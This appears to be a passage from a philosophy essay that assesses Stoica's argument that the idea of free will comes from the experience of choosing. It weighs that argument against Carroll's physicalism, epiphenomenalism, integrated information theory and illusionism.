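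Interactionists think that the mind changes how matter moves, so they deny the first premise of the objection. Carroll considers what laws they would need. They might change the Born rule so that the probability of an outcome depends on some mental quantity as well as on its amplitude. Alice's wanting coffee might then raise the probability that she chooses it from 0.64 to 0.9. Alternatively, the charge of an electron in her brain might depend on her state of mind. Such laws are logically possible, but nobody has specified the mental quantity, the equation it obeys, or what happens to the conservation of energy.

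Giving each particle its own mental state doesn't help. When physicists calculate how electrons scatter, they add up contributions from every state an electron can be in. The results match experiment if each electron has two spin states. If electrons could also be happy or sad, the results would be clearly different.

Carroll's case is strong, but it is an extrapolation. He concedes that experiments usually involve a few particles at a time, so the data don't necessarily exclude laws that take effect only in complex systems. The physicist Don Page, in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), says we have virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Carroll also exaggerates how much of physics is at stake. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) criticises his earlier remark that non-physical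 mental causes would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics". Physicists would presumably keep, for example, the theorem relating a particle's spin to how it behaves in groups, even if they discovered such causes.

On one version of closure, electrons in brains obey the known laws. Observations could refute this, so it isn't a metaphysical assumption in Stoica's sense. On another version, only physical things affect matter, which is harder to test. If physicists would count anything that observably moved matter as physical, as Ismael argues, nothing they observed could count against this second version, and we couldn't use it to learn whether Alice's experience affects what she says.

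In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, Simpson (2024) replies to Carroll that reality can have mental aspects without the known laws changing or closure being violated. He proposes that the cosmos as a whole has mental properties, which explain why nature is orderly. But on this view the cosmos has the intentions, and it is unclear how that would make the coffee Alice's choice.

Carroll thinks that experiences and choices are real, but that they belong to a different level of description from particles. He blames much of the confusion about free will on sentences that start at one level and end at another, such as "I tried to resist the pizza, but my atoms obeyed the standard model". At the human level, Alice's experience of hesitating can cause her to say that she hesitated. The same events can also be described in terms of particles, so the experience and the particles aren't competing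 causes. David Papineau defends a similar physicalism in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019).

If they are right, step 4 of the objection is false, because taking away the experience would mean taking away part of the physical cause. Stoica would then have to give up the claim that experience adds something from outside the physical world, but he would keep one useful point. Carroll says that there is a map from brain states to conscious states, and that we can't yet specify it. To draw it, scientists will have to find out which brain states go with the experience of choosing, and they will need people to report that experience.

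### Experience without effects

Someone who accepts closure but doesn't think experience is physical can say that the brain produces experience and that experience has no effects. This is epiphenomenalism. *Quanta and Qualia* (2016) explains how complete physical laws lead to it. If laws that never mention consciousness fully describe how a system behaves, the system will behave that way whatever its consciousness is like. Chalmers came close to this view in 1996. *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism* quotes him as saying the causal relevance of experience "remains open", but argues that his reasons for caution don't undermine the spirit of the epiphenomenalist argument.

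Epiphenomenalism undermines Stoica's fourth step, though it seems to suit him because it keeps experience and puts it beyond the reach of physics. He says that the idea of free will would probably never have occurred to us without our experience of choosing, which is a claim about what experience causes. If experience has no effects, it didn't cause anyone to talk about free will, or Stoica to write a paper about it. His zombie duplicate would have written the same paper and been wrong about where the idea came from. Carroll makes a similar complaint about every view on which experience leaves behaviour unchanged. On such views, he says, a person becomes "a zombie carrying around a sealed box", and nothing she says can depend on what is in the box.

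William James gave another reason to reject epiphenomenalism in the nineteenth century. Burns hurt and food is pleasant when we are hungry, as we should expect if pain and pleasure help us survive. If feelings did nothing, we would pull our hands away from a flame even if burns felt pleasant, so the match between what feels good and what is good for us would be a coincidence. The same is true of the feeling of deciding, which comes when we are weighing options and not when our hearts beat. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* counts James's argument among the reasons to expect new laws associated with consciousness, and mentions a proposal to look for departures from quantum theory on a quantum computer. But James's argument favours new laws only if experience isn't physical. If pain is a state of the brain, the known laws already give it effects.

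So Stoica needs experience to affect what people say. He could deny that physics is causally closed, or agree with Carroll that experiences are physical states at another level of description. The answer closest to his later work is that experience belongs to the inner nature of matter, and therefore does the causing that physicists describe from outside. Chalmers is attracted to a view of this kind, but admits it still seems lucky that experience plays this role, since something else might have played it and produced the same words.

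### The integrated-information account

In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) offer a more radical answer, based on integrated information theory. They take their own experience as the one thing that certainly exists. Each experience exists for the person who has it, and is a single whole that doesn't split into separate experiences, so they look for something physical with the same features. They define physical existence as the ability to affect things and be affected by them. To measure how far a group of nerve cells does this as a unit, they mathematically cut the group where the cut matters least and calculate how much of that ability is lost. They identify the group with the highest score as the physical basis of the person's experience, and expect it to lie mostly towards the back of the brain's outer layer.

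They hold that overlapping groups can't all exist in their own right, so only the one with the highest score does. When Alice is conscious, she exists as one large entity, and the neurons that make it up don't also exist as separate causes. Since only what exists can cause, Alice, rather than her neurons, causes her hand to reach for the coffee. She is free if she can imagine alternatives, weigh reasons, decide, and control what she then does. The alternatives must form "a fork in the mind", but physics needn't allow two futures.

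Tononi and colleagues can therefore accept that a good enough model of Alice's neurons would predict everything she says. They illustrate the difference between predicting and causing with two identical rows of dominoes that start falling together. The fall of the third domino in one row predicts the fall of the fourth in both rows, but it causes only the fourth in its own row to fall. In the same way, they think facts about neurons can predict Alice's words without producing them.

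The domino example doesn't quite support this. We know the third domino doesn't knock over anything in the other row because we could remove it and the other row would still fall. But if a surgeon silenced the neurons that Alice uses in deciding, her words would change. Tononi and colleagues can say that the surgeon altered Alice, but someone who thinks neurons are causes will say that the surgeon altered the neurons, and the operation fits both descriptions equally well.

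They propose experiments in which people make the same hand movement in four ways: as a reflex, in response to a magnetic pulse to the brain, on an urge (as in Libet's experiment), or after deciding which charity should get a donation. They predict that only the last two kinds of movement will start within the conscious group of cells, and that the donations will have the richer causal structure. These predictions could turn out to be wrong, which counts in the theory's favor. But someone who believes that neurons cause everything could accept all of these results. The claim that Alice, and not her neurons, was the cause looks like exactly what Stoica means by a metaphysical assumption. They reached it by reflecting on experience, as he would expect.

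The theory has particular trouble with reports. Tononi and colleagues describe a circuit of four logic gates that has integrated information, and a computer of 117 gates that simulates everything the circuit does but has zero integrated information as a whole. If engineers could simulate Alice's brain this way, the computer would say "I chose freely" whenever Alice would. On this theory it would be wrong, because it neither exists for itself nor causes anything. Chalmers concludes that integrated information seems to play no essential role in explaining what we say about experience. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) objects that the theory doesn't explain how a subject comes to know about her own experience, which is why it can credit something as simple as a photodiode with consciousness. So the theory might make Alice free, but her saying so would be poor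 evidence that she is.

### If the experience of freedom is an illusion

Stoica means his argument to hold even if the experience of freedom is an illusion. It does hold if the experience merely misleads Alice, since she could still have got the idea of free will from it. But for an illusionist such as Frankish, Alice has no inner feeling of freedom with special qualities, only a brain that represents her as having one. Her idea of free will then comes from that representation, which Vera, the imaginary scientist who has never chosen anything, could discover by studying Alice's brain. After working out which nerve cells stand for coffee and which for tea, Vera might find others that stand for Alice as able to take either. She would then have found the idea of free will by examining matter, which Stoica thought would probably never happen. She would know it as something people believe, as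 Dennett's anthropologist knows about the forest god.

Vera could also check whether Alice's belief is true. If Alice's brain represents her choice as one that nothing earlier settled, and Vera finds that earlier brain states did settle it, she would have refuted the belief without drawing on her own experience. She would need a theory of what makes a pattern of nerve cells represent one thing rather than another, and philosophers disagree about that. But this gap differs from the one Stoica describes, and nobody has shown that only experience could fill it.

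If the surveys of students are any guide, Vera would find different beliefs in different brains. Alice might believe that she could have had tea even if everything before her choice had been the same, while Bob might believe only that he could have had tea if he had wanted to. Vera could show that Alice was wrong about her choice and Bob was right about his. But to conclude whether they had free will, she would have to decide whose belief was about free will. She would only learn how many people shared each belief if she examined more brains.
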